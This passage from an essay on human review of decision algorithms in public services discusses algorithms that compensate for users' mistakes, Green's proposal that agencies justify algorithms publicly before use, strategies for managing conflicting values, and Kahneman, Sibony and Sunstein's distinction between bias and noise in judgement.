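For example, Alice is choosing among three routes on a map. She prefers route 1, then route 2, then route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best one. An algorithm with her preferences would suggest routes 1 and 2, leaving her with the same 10% chance of a mistake. An algorithm that suggests routes 1 and 3 removes that chance, because she never confuses those two.

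The result depends on which options the algorithm ranks differently from the user. Swapping two of the least valuable options helps the user, but moving the best option down the list harms them. Disagreement also harms the user when it involves options nearly as good as the best, or when the user is very unreliable.

The model measures how well users satisfy their own preferences, so it does nothing about a reviewer whose aims differ from the organisation's. It could help a recruiter who shares the firm's aims but makes mistakes. However, the second-best applicant would be left off the shortlist because she is so good that the recruiter might mistake her for the best, which would be hard to justify to her. A firm with two similar jobs to fill would also miss out on a good employee.

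Song and colleagues also examine one algorithm that serves people with different preferences. The algorithm that is best for users in total can leave some worse off than if they had chosen alone. In simulations based on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, each user saw three out of five kinds. Once users became accurate enough at recognising what they liked, a fixed menu benefited a smaller share of them. An organisation could face the same problem if it gives the same shortlist to skilled reviewers who disagree.

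### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Green doubts that better-designed review can fix most of these systems. He examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can perform the oversight described. He argues that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

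Such policies can also shift blame to frontline staff. After facial recognition software contributed to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigation. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the software.

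He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before using it, in a report that explains why the software is suitable for the decision and presents evidence that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the people who will do the job. The report would also include the agency's plan for monitoring overrides later. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report, and the City Council discusses it in public and votes.

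Public scrutiny of the software, experiments with staff and a change in who chooses the weights would together address several causes of the conflict. An agency that has to defend its software in public would find it harder to leave the goal unstated, and experiments with staff could reveal problems such as appointments that are too short. The weights would be chosen by people with a better claim to choose them than the software's buyers have.

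A small council might give up a useful tool because it cannot afford the experiments, and its staff would go on making unaided decisions that nobody has tested either. Laboratory results may not predict what people do when the waiting room is full. Green acknowledges that robust public participation remains an open challenge. He also relies on research in which people's overrides mostly made decisions worse. In the later Colorado trial, teams did well with a score they often disregarded, which suggests that such results depend on the setting and supports his demand for local evidence more than his general pessimism.

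Public approval doesn't remove the conflict between consistency and flexibility. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that changes none is useless. A city council that asks for both consistent decisions and full attention to every individual would give its reviewers the same impossible instruction.

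### Competing values without a common scale

The formula for an organisation's objective gives each competing value a weight. In *Managing value conflict in public policy*, Thacher and Rein (2004) argue that governments often use other strategies. They describe three, each of which can be rational in some institutions even if nobody can measure the values on a common scale.

One measure is to make a separate institution responsible for each value. An employment agency could tell counsellors to consider only what is best for the person in front of them and make a different office responsible for keeping admission rates equal. Counsellors would no longer have to serve both aims, and each aim would have a committed advocate. But the counsellors and the equality office would still compete over the same 100 places. If the office can change the counsellors' decisions, the counsellors are in effect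 only its advisers, and if it can't, it will mostly be limited to reporting on admission rates.

An organisation can also emphasise one value for a time and then another. The agency might spend a year reducing long-term unemployment, notice that women have fallen behind, and concentrate on them the following year. It never has to state how much of one value it would give up for the other, and it can respond to whichever problem has become worse. The result might look balanced over ten years, but an applicant only applies once, so a woman whom the agency turned down in the first year gains nothing from its new priority in the second.

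Finally, officials can reason from past cases by asking which earlier conflict the new case most resembles. A file of past overrides, with reasons and outcomes, would let a reviewer see that the office has twice made an exception for someone who had stopped caring for a parent, and that both people finished the course. This approach is more flexible than a rule and more consistent than unaided judgement. But it requires comparing people, and Binns defends a strict version of individual justice that rules this out. It also repeats old prejudices if the file consists mostly of exceptions for one group.

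According to *The Values of the Management of Value Conflict*, researchers have since added other strategies, such as incrementalism, and present them as ways of finding answers in the common interest. The paper identifies an apparent contradiction in these accounts. A manager can use the strategies for other purposes, for example by announcing a new priority whenever the figures for the old one look bad. De Graaf (2025) argues in *Value-based governance* that governing should involve explicit reasoning about values. This offers some protection against such misuse, because a manager who has to give reasons for changing a priority can't easily admit that the change was made to hide bad figures.

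### Moral judgement and uniform rules

All three strategies leave some judgement to frontline staff. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka examines that judgement in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), drawing on his time as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency. He agrees with Lipsky that policies contain vague and conflicting goals, and argues that staff need discretion to respond to them sensibly. But daily pressure tends to narrow their attention to one thing that matters, and they neglect the rest. Some become indifferent and just process people, some concentrate on catching cheats, and others devote themselves to helping a few clients.

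Zacka's remedy is partly to keep people with different attitudes in an office and let them challenge each other. A colleague who worries about fraud can question a counsellor who believes every story, and the counsellor can remind that colleague that most applicants are honest. Agreement targets and fear of blame work against this by pushing everyone towards the same attitude. His account makes a good case for time to discuss difficult decisions, which managers are often tempted to cut because it produces nothing they can count.

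Clients may see the mixture differently, because they usually meet only one of these people. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organisations greatly underestimate how much such decisions vary. At an insurance company, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. The authors call unwanted variation of this kind noise, and distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction. The average squared error of a set of judgements is

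$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose counsellors who estimate applicants' chances of finding work have a bias of 6 percentage points and noise of 8. Their error is 36 + 64 = 100. A rule that treats everyone with the same record alike might have a bias of 9 points and no noise, which gives an error of 81. The rule is more biased than the counsellors and still more accurate.

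Averaging human judgements can be more accurate than applying a rule. If two counsellors judge each applicant independently and the office averages their estimates, the noise term halves and the error falls to 36 + 32 = 68, which is lower than the rule's error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend independent judgements of this kind, along with breaking a decision into parts and assessing each separately. They also accept that removing all noise could cost too much or leave people feeling that nobody had listened to them. A second counsellor also doubles the staff time, and averaging does not remove a mistake that both counsellors make.

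The formula depends on each case having a correct answer, such as the applicant's real chance of finding work. It is less helpful when one judge thinks that youth makes a defendant less culpable and another thinks that the victim's suffering should count for more. Both views are respectable, and neither judge has made a measurable error. Zacka's argument is strongest in such cases. But two similar defendants still receive different sentences depending on which judge was working that day, however carefully each judge thought about the case.

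A rule would end this lottery by applying one judge's values to everybody. That seems justified when the same conflict recurs and a body with the authority to settle it has done so. A rule is much less suitable for circumstances nobody has considered before, because it would only apply the same oversight to everyone. When reviewers discuss their cases, an exception they keep agreeing on is a good candidate for a rule.

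### Whether the reviewer's position is unresolvable

Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that reviewers are in a "potentially unresolvable" position between individual decisions and the organisation's strategic aims, because they have less practical power than people expect and may not be able to understand the strategy.

Both reasons concern how organisations arrange the work. Managers can explain a strategy, publish totals and give reviewers the authority to act, and the paper itself recommends some of these measures. Its argument therefore shows that reviewers are often in an impossible position, but not that this position is unavoidable. The word "potentially" may be meant to allow for this.

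A better argument for the claim comes from cases in which everyone is well informed and well-meaning. If 101 people each have a good claim to one of 100 places, handbooks, totals and incentives can't create another place. The paper proposes treating reviewers, to some extent, as political decision-makers with a clear scope and clear limits. Many reviewers already act this way, but they are unelected and applicants can't vote them out.

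The organisation could take such decisions away from the reviewer. She would report that 101 people qualify for 100 places, and a manager or a committee would choose between them, draw lots or pay for another place. The conflict of values would remain, but she would no longer have to settle it. Lipsky's account suggests why organisations rarely do this. Vague goals let managers promise both equal treatment and individual attention, and a reviewer who quietly decides who gets the last place spares them from choosing in public.
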